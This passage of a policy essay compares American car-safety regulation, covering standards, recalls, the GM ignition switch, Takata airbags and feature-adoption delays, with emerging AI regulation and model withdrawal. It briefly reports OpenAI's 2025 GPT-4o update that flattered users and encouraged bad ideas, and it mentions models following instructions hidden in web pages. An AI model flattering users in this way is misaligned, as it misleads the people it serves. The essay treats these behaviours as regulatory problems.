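| NHTSA added 19 new standards between 1974 and 2003 | Fifty of the 59 rules in a 2004 study had no measured effect, or a negligible one, on the cost and weight of cars |

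Coglianese is more convincing about 1972. NHTSA's proposals increased two years later, which should not have happened if one court decision had paralysed the agency. Mashaw and Harfst are more convincing about lawsuits. If both sides score the early cases the same way, NHTSA won four of its first ten and about ten of the next 13, as one would expect if it had stopped asking for much. The cost figures are less decisive than either side suggests. Nearly all of the increase in costs after 1974 came from airbags and stronger side-crash protection. NHTSA made those changes by amending old standards, but for carmakers they were substantial new requirements.

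The two accounts also agree more than they seem to. Mashaw and Harfst's 2017 explanation covers Congress and the White House as well as the courts, and they too treat the interlock as a disaster for the agency. Coglianese pointed out that some early rules had also copied industry practice. The first windshield-washer standard, for example, simply told carmakers to follow a recommendation from the Society of Automotive Engineers. The agency's early period was therefore less bold than its reputation suggests, and drivers' anger at the badly chosen interlock probably did at least as much as the judges to end it.

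When Congress began pressing NHTSA for rules again, it did not always follow the statistics. In the 2000s it held hearings on drivers who reversed over small children, and parents who had lost children testified. NHTSA repeatedly advised that these accidents were rare and the remedies expensive, but Congress required a rule anyway. NHTSA eventually estimated that better rear visibility, mainly from cameras, would save 13 to 15 lives a year, at $15.9 million to $26.3 million per life. At the time, it usually valued a life at $6.1 million. Congress also told NHTSA to consider requiring power windows that reverse when they meet an obstruction. NHTSA proposed to require them only where carmakers already supplied them, and reported that both the costs and the benefits would be zero. It dropped the proposal after lawmakers complained.

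### Lobbying over AI rules

The fight over AI rules has so far taken place mostly in state legislatures, before there is any standard to challenge in court. The most ambitious early attempt, California's SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess the risk of catastrophe and to be able to shut a model down completely. It would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million.

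*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review article, reports that an early draft of that definition also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one above the calculation threshold. Technology companies and trade associations objected, and legislators removed the clause. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly on the grounds that it would not cover smaller, specialised models that might turn out to be just as dangerous. Lobbying had thus helped create a gap that Newsom cited when he rejected the bill. The interlock has a similar history. Ford promoted it, NHTSA accepted it reluctantly, and the public blamed NHTSA.

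The thresholds had another flaw. They would have written the computing prices of 2024 into California law, much as NHTSA had built the low belt use of the 1970s into its airbag test. A model had to exceed both thresholds to be covered, so it would have fallen outside the law once developers could do the calculations for less than $100 million. A think tank had projected that the cost would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. State officials could have changed the calculation threshold from 2027, but they could not have lowered the dollar threshold.

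Newsom wanted a law more firmly based on evidence and commissioned the expert report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require them to be able to shut a model down. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had accepted European rules or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

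New York's RAISE Act also became milder before it was signed. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and called for a federal law.

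Some developers and investors have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Carmakers also preferred one national rule to fifty. The 1966 Act gave them one by barring states from setting a different standard on any point that a federal standard covers. But the Act also created a federal regulator, whereas the 2025 ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. In late 2026 the White House accord was still voluntary, and no federal agency had the power over AI models that NHTSA received over cars in 1966.

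The AI industry began spending on politics early in the dispute. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

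Anthropic's donation differs from what carmakers did. Individual carmakers sometimes broke ranks, as General Motors briefly did with airbags, but none paid to elect supporters of stricter rules. The main organised funding for stricter rules came from insurers, who had a lasting interest in airbags because people would keep crashing cars. An AI developer's support for regulation is less dependable because it may change with the company's position in the market. Rivals can also say that the developer only wants rules that smaller companies cannot afford.

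The content of the rules differs even more. When NHTSA proposed passive restraints, engineers could already show how well a belt or an airbag protected a dummy in a crash. No AI safeguard's effect on serious harm has been measured as well, which is one reason the new state laws require developers to describe their precautions but don't prescribe any. Critics of SB 1047 also doubted that developers could foresee a model's risks well enough for the required assessments to be useful. A regulator that required a particular AI safeguard today might repeat the mistake of the 1991 mandate.

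But AI regulators could avoid part of NHTSA's problem. Carmakers needed years and new factory tools to put airbags into enough cars for anyone to measure the results. An AI developer can turn on a new safeguard for a random share of users and compare them with the rest within weeks. A law could require such trials and make a safeguard compulsory only if it worked, which would give judges the real-world evidence that NHTSA lacked. The trials would show whether a safeguard reduces common harms and whether it annoys people as much as the interlock did, but not whether it prevents a catastrophe too rare to occur during a trial.

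## Recalls and withdrawals

Standards don't fix faults in cars that people already own. American law relies on recalls for that, and they became the busiest part of NHTSA's work. In 2025 makers announced 891 vehicle recalls covering 29.3 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). That is far more vehicles than Americans buy new in a year.

### From complaint to repair

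Most recalls start with reports from the road. By the mid-2010s drivers were sending NHTSA more than 45,000 complaints a year, on top of the makers' early-warning reports. Staff look for patterns in this material, and NHTSA may investigate if they find one. Only 102 of the vehicle recalls in 2025 followed an NHTSA investigation, but they covered just over half of the recalled vehicles. Mashaw and Harfst doubt that the other recalls were truly voluntary, because a maker that keeps quiet about a defect can never be sure NHTSA won't find it.

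A maker that decides a fault is a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA, and must explain how and when it reached that decision. If it appears from the dates that the maker waited too long, NHTSA can fine it. Fines for failures in reporting defects and handling recalls came to $470 million in 2015. In practice, the five days start only when the maker decides the fault is a safety defect, so a company whose engineers think a fault is merely annoying may not report it for years.

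The maker must then write to every registered owner it can reasonably find, within 60 days of notifying NHTSA, even if it has no repair to offer yet. NHTSA's figures for 2021 to 2025 show how long owners waited for one:

| Time until a repair was available | Share of vehicle recalls | Share of recalled vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 months | 79% | 53% |
| 2 to 6 months | 15% | 26% |
| 6 to 12 months | 5% | 17% |
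| More than a year | 1% | 4% |

Large recalls tend to take longer, presumably because makers have to produce so many parts. Most owners keep driving in the meantime. For the most dangerous defects, makers tell owners to stop driving, or to park outside in case the car catches fire.

Since 2015, carmakers have had to offer free recall repairs for 15 years instead of ten. Some repairs are now software updates sent directly to the car. Carmakers report every quarter how many vehicles they have repaired. For recalls that began in 2024, the average completion rate was 73.4%. Since 2014, the rate has varied between about 62% and 73% without a clear trend.

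NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) identifies the age of the car as the main reason for missed repairs. Owners complete about 87% of repairs on cars up to three years old, which usually go back to a dealer for servicing. Older cars change hands, and recall letters go to people who have sold them or moved. One carmaker found that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not be receiving its letters. NHTSA cannot force anyone to have a car repaired. Dealers may not sell a new car with an outstanding recall, but the ban doesn't cover most used cars. The California Office of Traffic Safety (2026) put the number of American vehicles with outstanding recalls at 53.2 million, or one in five.

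### Why recalls were easy to order

Carmakers often defeat NHTSA's standards in court but seldom its recalls. Two decisions by a federal appeals court in the 1970s made recalls hard to challenge. The first, in 1975, concerned wheels that broke on General Motors pickup trucks, often because owners had overloaded them. The court held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in ordinary use, including misuse the maker could foresee, and that NHTSA did not have to explain why they failed.

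The second, in 1977, concerned a steering part in old Cadillacs. General Motors argued that the part usually broke at low speed and had hurt few people. The court replied that losing control of the steering is plainly dangerous, and that the law exists to prevent injuries. After that, NHTSA could win by showing that a part essential to safety kept failing, without proving that anyone had been hurt.

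The evidence for a recall already exists when NHTSA needs it, which was seldom true of standards meant to force new technology. American courts so favoured releasing first and fixing later long before AI developers did. A retired NHTSA lawyer wrote in 2001 that carmakers had almost always given in before the agency made a formal finding.

NHTSA reached the limit of this power in its case against General Motors over the X-cars, compact cars that went on sale for the 1980 model year. The agency alleged that their rear wheels locked too early under braking, which can make a car spin. It could not identify a broken part or explain why one might fail. Its evidence was owners' complaints, some of which its own publicity may have prompted, and the X-cars were no worse than comparable cars. In 1988 the appeals court ruled for General Motors. If NHTSA thought that cars in general braked badly, it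 had to write a standard. General Motors still lost sales, because the case had kept the alleged fault in the news.

A similar limit would matter a great deal for AI, because many known faults, such as inventing facts or following instructions hidden in a web page, affect every developer's models to some degree. A regulator with NHTSA's recall power could act against a model that was unusually prone to one of these faults, but it would need a standard to deal with a weakness that all models share.

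### The General Motors ignition switch

In several small General Motors cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, a heavy key ring or a bump in the road could turn the ignition out of the "run" position. The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbags also lost power, so they failed to inflate in a crash.

General Motors hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken so long to recall these cars. He interviewed more than 230 people and told the Senate what he had found in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014). Automotive Fleet summarised a government audit of NHTSA's part in the delay.

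| When | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| By 2002 | A General Motors engineer | Approved a switch that turned far more easily than the company's own specification allowed |
| 2003 | NHTSA | Received its first data on the switch |
| 2004–05 | General Motors engineers | Knew that the engine could cut out, but not that this disabled the airbags |
| April 2006 | The engineer who had approved the switch | Approved a stiffer one without changing the part number |
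| 2006–07 | Police in Wisconsin | Raised a link between the ignition and the airbags after a fatal Cobalt crash |
| 2007 | NHTSA | Considered the airbag failures and decided not to investigate |
| 2011 | General Motors' outside lawyers | Warned that juries might punish the company for its delay |
| 2013 | An expert working for a victim's family | Took two switches apart and found that they differed |
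| February 2014 | General Motors | Began the recall |

The first mistake was classifying a stalled engine as an inconvenience. As a result, the engineers spent their meetings discussing whether a fix was worth the money, and nobody there had reason to think about the five-day deadline.

The unchanged part number then hid the cause. Investigators at General Motors could see that airbags failed far more often in older Cobalts than in those from 2008 onwards, but they believed every Cobalt had the same switch, so the switch did not seem to explain the difference. The engineer told them he had never changed it, and according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) he repeated this under oath. The expert, whom The Fiscal Times named as Mark Hood, settled the question by comparing the parts. General Motors still took another ten months to begin the recall.

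NHTSA had enough information to act much sooner. It later admitted that it had discounted the Wisconsin police report, according to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case*. The Center for Auto Safety's notes on the audit show that screeners of the early-warning data passed on only 27, or 3%, of the complaints about the recalled cars. Eleven of the 27 mentioned airbags that had not inflated, but more senior staff saw no trend worth pursuing. General Motors had also sent 13 internal field reports about airbags. NHTSA did not analyse 12 of them until after the recall, because they were in a newer Word format that its software could not read.

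General Motors at first said it knew of 13 deaths. CNNMoney (2015) reported that the company's compensation fund paid claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, totaling $594.5 million. The fund settled claims without requiring proof at trial, so its count may include some doubtful ones. But anyone who relied on the company's figure in early 2014 would have underestimated the deaths by a factor of nearly ten.

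### Takata's airbags

The defect in Takata's airbags continued to kill people after it was known. Takata, a Japanese supplier, made inflators that used ammonium nitrate to produce gas. Years of heat and humidity can break down this chemical so that it burns too fast, bursting the inflator and spraying metal fragments at the people in the car. Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) reports at least 28 deaths and more than 400 injuries in the United States since 2009. In 2017, Takata agreed to plead guilty to fraud and pay $1 billion in criminal penalties.

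Carmakers have recalled about 67 million Takata airbags in America, the largest car recall in the country's history. NHTSA reports that 91% now have replacements, which leaves about 6 million. The vehicle-history company CARFAX put the number still unrepaired at 4.8 million in July 2026, according to Consumer Reports. NHTSA's *FCA Issues “Do Not Drive” Warning for All Vehicles* records that in February Chrysler's parent company told the owners of about 225,000 unrepaired vehicles to stop driving them. The chemical in the remaining inflators keeps degrading, so each one tends to become more dangerous with time, and the last tenth may carry much more than a tenth of the original risk.

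The remaining owners are hard to reach. Honda recalled a 2002 Accord in 2011 and tried more than 300 times to contact its owner, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022). Nobody repaired the car, and its airbag killed someone in Kentucky. Ford sent more than a hundred notices to another owner's home, then text messages and a visitor, before a fatal crash. Ford had completed 97% of that recall, Claims Journal reported.

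NHTSA learned from the Takata campaign that a single letter is much less effective than repeated contact through several channels. Visiting people at home works but is expensive. In one pilot, nearly half of the owner records were wrong. Repairs doubled in some cases when dealers received better incentives and offered mobile repairs or free towing. On 1 December 2026, the trustee of a fund for Takata's victims asked every state to refuse to renew a car's registration until the owner has had the airbag replaced, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026). This rule would reach second-hand buyers, who have to register their cars, but it would be unfair where parts were not yet available, so states would need to make exceptions.

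In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.1 million American vehicles with a later type of Takata inflator, which contains a drying agent. None of these inflators had burst, but engineers had tested samples, simulated how the propellant ages, and seen early signs of the same decay. Engineers knew what to look for from the earlier deaths and understood the propellant's chemistry, so this time they could act before anyone was hurt.

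### Whether recalls save lives

A recall can remove a lethal part, but it is much harder to show that the whole programme is worth its cost. NHTSA's advisory council wrote of this question in 1976, "Curiously, no one knows." Mashaw and Harfst found that little had changed four decades later.

One reason for doubt is that vehicle failures seldom cause crashes. In NHTSA's national survey of crash causes from 2005 to 2007, investigators judged a vehicle failure to be the critical reason for 130 of 5,471 crashes, or 2.4%. Mashaw and Harfst cite a figure of under 1% for 2014, though it excludes poor maintenance and came from the head of a carmakers' association. These figures understate what recalls could achieve, because some defects injure people in crashes that have other causes. If a driver ran a red light and a Takata inflator burst in the resulting crash, such a survey would not attribute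 the crash to vehicle failure.

In a 2005 working paper, the economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva compared groups of similar drivers and found 20% fewer crashes among cars whose owners had the recall repair done. Mashaw and Harfst cite the same economists for a reduction of about 10% among recalled vehicles. The two figures could be compatible, since many owners of recalled cars never get the repair.

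McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, objected that the economists had not ruled out other explanations. People who respond to a recall letter may already be more careful drivers, and cars are driven less as they age. McDonald was a lawyer for Volkswagen, but these are serious objections. His argument that effective recalls should have visibly reduced national road deaths is less persuasive, because recalled cars are only part of the traffic and Americans were driving more each year.

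The crash survey provides another check. Suppose unrepaired defects caused every vehicle failure in it, and one car in five had such a defect, as today. If those cars crashed about as often as others, defects would account for about 12% of their crashes. A 20% reduction would then be impossible, and even a 10% reduction would require recalled defects to cause nearly all vehicle failures. But many of the failures in the survey involved tires and brakes, which can also fail from wear, so the true effect on crashes is probably well below 10%.

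Mashaw and Harfst estimate that recalls cost about $4 billion a year. They multiply NHTSA's estimate of $100 per vehicle by 21 million vehicles a year to get $2.1 billion, then add at least as much again for indirect costs, based on a study of how share prices fell after recalls. At the time, NHTSA usually valued a life at $6.1 million, so to justify that cost, recalls would have to prevent about 650 deaths a year, or fewer deaths and many injuries.

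That test is too strict. The total assumes that every owner gets the repair, but only about two-thirds do, and a fall in one maker's share price may be partly offset by gains for its rivals. If we count only direct costs and assume that two-thirds of vehicles are repaired, the number of deaths recalls would need to prevent drops to about 230 a year. The ignition switch killed about 12 people a year over a decade, so recalls would need to prevent the harm from roughly 19 such defects at any one time, and nobody has shown that they do.

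McDonald also asked whether recalls might kill more people than they save. If 30 million owners each drive 20 miles to a dealer and back, some will die on the way. He calculated 4.3 deaths a year, but the death rate he used gives 8.6. Even the higher number is smaller than the number of deaths the ignition switch caused each year, and many owners combine the repair with a service visit. His better example is a recall of General Motors vans whose seat belt chime stopped a fraction of a second too soon.

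None of these calculations includes deterrence. A maker that expects to pay for a recall has a reason to test parts more carefully before selling them, and the people this saves don't appear in any record. Recalls may therefore be worth more than the evidence shows, but repairs to cars already sold are unlikely to have had much effect on the national death rate.

### Changing a model that everyone shares

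An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can avoid most of the trouble carmakers have in finding owners. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged them in bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that none of the tests a model had to pass before release checked for flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the other results looked good. After complaints over the weekend, OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

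No car recall has ever reached every owner in a day, but the faulty update had spread just as fast, through a service with about 500 million weekly users. A developer can send a bad update to all its users at once, whereas a carmaker that introduces a bad part puts it into the cars it builds that month. Releasing updates to a small share of users first would limit the damage while keeping most of the advantage of fast withdrawal.

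A fix to ChatGPT also may not reach every copy of the model. Businesses that build products on a model often choose a specific version so that their software doesn't change without warning. They keep that version and its faults until they switch or the developer shuts it down.

Quick changes can also confuse investigators. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times under the same name, much as General Motors put a new switch in the Cobalt under the old part number. Someone later comparing reports of harm from different months could mistake the effect of an update for a change in how people were using the model. Publishing a dated version number for every change would prevent this and take little effort.

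Users may not want a model withdrawn. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were angry, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI gave the model back to paying subscribers. Safety was not the stated reason for the removal, but a withdrawal for safety might meet a similar reaction. Getting rid of the ignition interlock in cars took an act of Congress, but complaints were enough to change the decision of OpenAI, which wanted to keep its subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

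### Planning a withdrawal in advance

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made the first detailed proposal for handling such cases. They argued that tests before release will miss some dangers, and that others will appear only when people find new ways to use a model. They wanted developers to keep full shutdown as a last resort and have less drastic responses ready, such as blocking certain users, limiting how often people use the model, removing a feature or forbidding a particular use.

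In one of their scenarios, a company raises the hourly limit on customers' requests, which for the first time makes it practical to run the model as an autonomous agent. Journalists then discover that such agents are helping to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers that depend on the model, such as emergency services, and tells customers and government agencies why. It lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the culprits and adding safeguards.

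Most of the work in this scenario happens before the incident. O'Brien and colleagues divide the process into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. During preparation, the company decides what would trigger a restriction, who has the authority to order it and what customers will use instead. They also recommend writing the possibility of restrictions into contracts, so that customers can't say they weren't warned. A restriction can disrupt customers in a way that a car recall rarely does. A recalled car usually still runs, but a hospital or power company that has built its work around a model may come to a halt when the developer turns it off.

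The researchers also expected developers to hesitate to withdraw models. A company that does so loses money, may invite lawsuits, and may lose customers to a less careful rival. The researchers therefore called for the industry to work out a common approach with regulators.

Some of this has since happened. OpenAI went through much the same stages with its long-running model in July 2026. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable by their own criteria. Under these plans, developers would order withdrawals themselves. General Motors also had committees and procedures for safety problems, but they failed because its engineers did not see the ignition switch as a safety problem.

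### Who can order a withdrawal

Outside the companies, the European Commission has the clearest power to have a model recalled or withdrawn. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it has serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

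The other powers are narrower or less direct:

| Authority | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA (for cars) | Order a maker to recall a defective model | Cannot make owners get the repair |
| European Commission | Require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Covers only the EU market |
| European data protection authorities | Stop a company from processing people's personal data | Need a breach of privacy law |
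| US Federal Trade Commission | Seek orders against unfair or deceptive practices, including deletion of a model | Must bring a case against each company |
| California's attorney general | Seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53 | The law provides no power to order a withdrawal |

Regulators have already used some of these indirect powers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Both cases concerned personal data, and these authorities would have had much weaker legal grounds to act against a model that helped people make weapons but handled their data lawfully.

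The Commission's power also has a different trigger from NHTSA's. NHTSA can count broken parts, and courts have held that a significant number is enough. The Commission must judge systemic risk, which means harm on a very large scale, much of which may not have happened yet. It can therefore act earlier than NHTSA could in the ignition switch case, but a developer will find it easier to dispute the evidence. Until courts have ruled on a few such orders, it will be unclear how much evidence the Commission needs.

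None of these authorities can recall an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their proposal because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. In January 2025 Italy's regulator ordered a block on the Chinese company DeepSeek's app, but people could still download its models and run them on their own computers. A developer can take down the official copy and publish a safer version, but users don't have to switch, and anyone who wants the dangerous version can keep it.

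State registration records help carmakers reach the owner of even a 20-year-old Accord, but nobody keeps a register of people who have downloaded an open-weight model. The developer of such a model therefore has to make the decision that corresponds to a recall before release, when it knows least about what people will do with the model.

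## How long a fix takes to reach most users

A recall changes cars that people already own, but most new safety features reach drivers only when they replace their cars. Before a fix reaches most drivers, people have to recognise the harm, engineers have to find a remedy, a regulator has to adopt a rule, makers have to phase the remedy into new cars, and owners have to scrap their old ones. Some of these stages overlap, because makers often sell a feature for years before a regulator requires it.

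The table gives dates for five features. The first-sale dates for the last three come from the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). The institute, an affiliate of IIHS, pools insurers' claims. The halfway dates for belts and airbags come from Kahane's year-by-year tables and cover cars but not light trucks.

| Feature | First sold in America | Rule | All new cars must have it | Half of those on the road have it |
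|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point front belts | By the 1965 models | Early 1970s | 1974 models | 1978 |
| Frontal airbags | Mid-1970s | 1993, on Congress's orders | 1998 models | 2000 |
| Electronic stability control | 1995 models | 2007 | September 2011 | Between 2015 and 2019 |
| Rear-view cameras | 2002 models | 2014 | May 2018 | About 2021 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 models | 2024 | September 2029, or 2031 if NHTSA's proposal passes | About 2028 (forecast) |

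Three-point belts took about 13 years to spread from the first few cars to half of all cars, while the other features took about 19 to 25 years. The belt requirement took effect almost all at once, so the share of new cars with the belts rose from 26% in model year 1973 to 100% in 1974. Politics caused most of the delay for airbags.

The date for stability control is a range because the sources count differently. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2015) found it available on 47% of vehicles in 2014, but that includes cars on which it was an optional extra the buyer may not have bought. Kahane's stricter count was about 21% in 2012, which suggests a halfway date of about 2019.

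### Three features and their rules

Many new vehicles had stability control before NHTSA required it. The institute dates the first American models with it to 1995, though Kahane's tables show none until 1998. His figures for light trucks support Mashaw and Harfst's view that the rule followed the industry. By the 2008 model year, the last before the rule began to apply, 62% of new light trucks had stability control. Only 30% of new cars had it that year and 36% the next, but the share then rose to 75% in a single year as the phase-in tightened. The rule therefore probably did more for cars than for pickups and SUVs.

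The rule requiring rear-view cameras came three years late. In February 2008 Congress gave NHTSA three years to improve what drivers can see behind them. NHTSA proposed a rule in December 2010 but missed the deadline two months later, and the transport secretary postponed the rule several times. Parents and safety groups sued in September 2013. NHTSA issued the rule on 31 March 2014, the day before a court was due to hear the case, and gave makers until May 2018, a decade after Congress acted, to comply fully. Makers were already fitting cameras, which were standard on 31% of 2014 model lines and optional on another 57%. NHTSA expected the rule to save only 13 to 15 lives a year, so the three-year delay led to perhaps 45 deaths at most.

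Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a driver is about to hit something. Twenty carmakers voluntarily agreed to put it in nearly all their new lighter vehicles by the production year that began in September 2022. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done the same for heavier pickups and vans. The agreement brought the technology to lighter vehicles about seven years before the federal rule's 2029 deadline, but the rule is much stricter. It requires systems to work at up to 90 miles per hour and to avoid hitting cars and pedestrians in a series of tests.

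On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving most makers two more years to comply, until September 2031. In the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In early tests, systems on 2025 models struggled at high speed and in poor light. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, so the 2029 deadline still stood in early December. A campaign group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the extension "an unnecessary delay".

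Poor results on today's cars are a weak reason to delay a standard meant to force carmakers to improve their technology. NHTSA has a better reason, which is that a car that brakes hard unnecessarily can cause a crash, and it has asked for data on how often that happens. The airbag deaths of the 1990s show why a regulator would want that data before making a system compulsory.

### How quickly old cars disappear

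After a rule takes full effect, the rest of the wait depends on how fast owners replace their cars. Suppose they replace a share s of all cars each year, and every new car has the feature. After one year, a share 1 - s of cars still lacks it. After two years the share is (1 - s)², and after t years it is (1 - s)^t. The share with the feature is therefore:

1 - (1 - s)^t

If every new car has a new safety feature and owners replace one car in 15 each year, regardless of age, half of all cars will have the feature after about 10 years and 90% after about 33.

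Kahane's tables offer a check. By 1995 nearly every new car had a frontal airbag, and so did 23% of the cars on the road. Starting the model from that point gives these results:

| Year | Cars with frontal airbags, by Kahane's count | Cars with frontal airbags, by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 23% | 23% |
| 2000 | 55% | 46% |
| 2004 | 77% | 59% |
| 2008 | 90% | 69% |
| 2012 | 95% | 76% |

The model underestimates how fast the feature spreads, and its error grows with time. In the model, a new car and a 20-year-old one are equally likely to be scrapped, but owners mostly scrap old cars, which are the ones without the feature. Cars without airbags disappeared at about 10% a year in the late 1990s, when many of them were still fairly new, and at about 17% a year from 2000 to 2008.

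The opposite assumption is that every car lasts exactly 15 years. Owners would still replace one in 15 each year, but the share of cars with the feature would rise by the same amount each year. It would go from 23% to 90% in 10 years, compared with 29 years under the first model. Airbags took 13 years, so the second model better predicts how long the last few old cars take to replace. Three-point belts similarly passed 90% about 13 years after the 1974 models.

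Cars now last longer, so safety features take longer to reach most users. The National Safety Council puts the average age of an American passenger vehicle at 12.8 years, about 10% higher than a decade earlier. In 2015 the Highway Loss Data Institute expected stability control to be available on 95% of vehicles by 2032. In 2024 it forecast 2034 instead, 23 years after the requirement took full effect.

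Slow turnover also limits how much a rule can speed up adoption. The institute calculated in 2015 that immediately requiring systems that warn of a crash ahead or brake to avoid it would have brought forward the date when 95% of vehicles had them by only six years, from 2045 to 2039. Turnover will also slow the spread of the stricter emergency braking that NHTSA wants to postpone. The 2028 date for reaching half of all vehicles refers to the systems on sale today. If few cars meet the new standard before 2031, half of all vehicles may not meet it until around 2040.

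### What a year of delay costs

Leaving a safety feature out of one model year loses as many lives as the feature would save in one year if every car had it. A model year that makes up a share s of all cars stays on the road for an average of 1/s years, so the lost protection equals s × 1/s = 1 year of protection for all cars. These deaths are spread over the life of the cars, which makes them easy to overlook.

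The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Electronic Stability Control (ESC) saved an estimated 1,144 lives* (2014) estimates how many people stability control saved in 2012. That year, 734 people died in single-vehicle crashes in cars that had it as standard. Stability control prevents 37.8% of such deaths, so those 734 were 62.2% of the people who would have died without it. Dividing 734 by 0.622 gives 1,180, so it saved an estimated 446 people. The same calculation for light trucks, with 551 deaths and a 55.9% reduction, gives 698 people saved.

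Only about 20% of cars and 22% of light trucks had stability control that year. Scaling both figures up to all vehicles gives about 5,300 lives saved a year. Scaling up Kahane's broader count of 1,362 lives saved in 2012 gives about 6,300. Both estimates are probably somewhat high, because people drive newer cars more than older ones. They fall within the range of 5,300 to 9,600 that NHTSA forecast when it issued the rule.

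On the lower figure, each model year without stability control would eventually have led to about 5,300 more deaths. The rule prevented only some of these, since makers were already installing the system. If they had kept to the pace they planned in 2006 and reached every new vehicle in 2015, the latest date Mashaw and Harfst thought likely, the additional vehicles without it would have added up to about four-fifths of one model year, or roughly 4,000 deaths. By this estimate, the rule saved a substantial number of lives even though it supposedly codified what the industry was already doing.

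The slow replacement of old cars causes a far greater loss than that. Even if every new car had gained stability control on the same day, people would have kept driving the old ones. The wait loses seven and a half years of the full benefit, or about 40,000 lives, under the straight-line model, and 15 years of it under the slower model. Regulators could not have avoided most of this loss, because adding stability control to an old car is expensive.

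The proposed delay to the emergency braking rule is shorter, at two years. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year once all vehicles complied. The delay would therefore lead to about 720 more deaths if carmakers waited until the new deadline, and fewer if some complied early.

### Which delays remain for AI

With cars, the delay that causes the most deaths is the wait for old cars to be replaced. AI developers can almost entirely avoid this delay, at least for models that run on their own servers and have not been released for download. OpenAI took only days to withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. It can still take a long time to recognize a problem, make rules and change users' habits.

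A repair that takes a day helps little if the fault goes unnoticed for years, and less visible faults take longer to recognize. Every user could see the flattery, but only OpenAI and the users involved could see conversations about suicide. OpenAI did not publish its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning until October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022.

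The habit of not wearing seat belts delayed their benefits more than engineering did. Kahane found only one abrupt improvement in car safety between 1960 and 2012, and it came when states began to require people to wear the belts they already had. The lives saved each year by vehicle safety features rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to 11,300 in 1988, mostly without changes to the cars.

Optional AI safeguards have the same weakness. The parental controls that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2025 work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. AI developers can turn a safeguard on for everyone and make it hard to remove, an option carmakers lost when Congress banned the ignition interlock. Developers may be reluctant to do this if users find the safeguard as irritating as drivers found the interlock.

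Delays in fixing AI do more harm because its use is growing quickly. Americans drive only about 1% more each year, so a year's delay in fixing cars does about the same harm whenever it happens. ChatGPT's weekly users tripled in the 13 months to December 2024. If use keeps growing at that rate and the harm per user stays the same, a problem that goes unfixed for 22 months does about three times as much harm as it would if use stayed constant.

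### Model releases and laws

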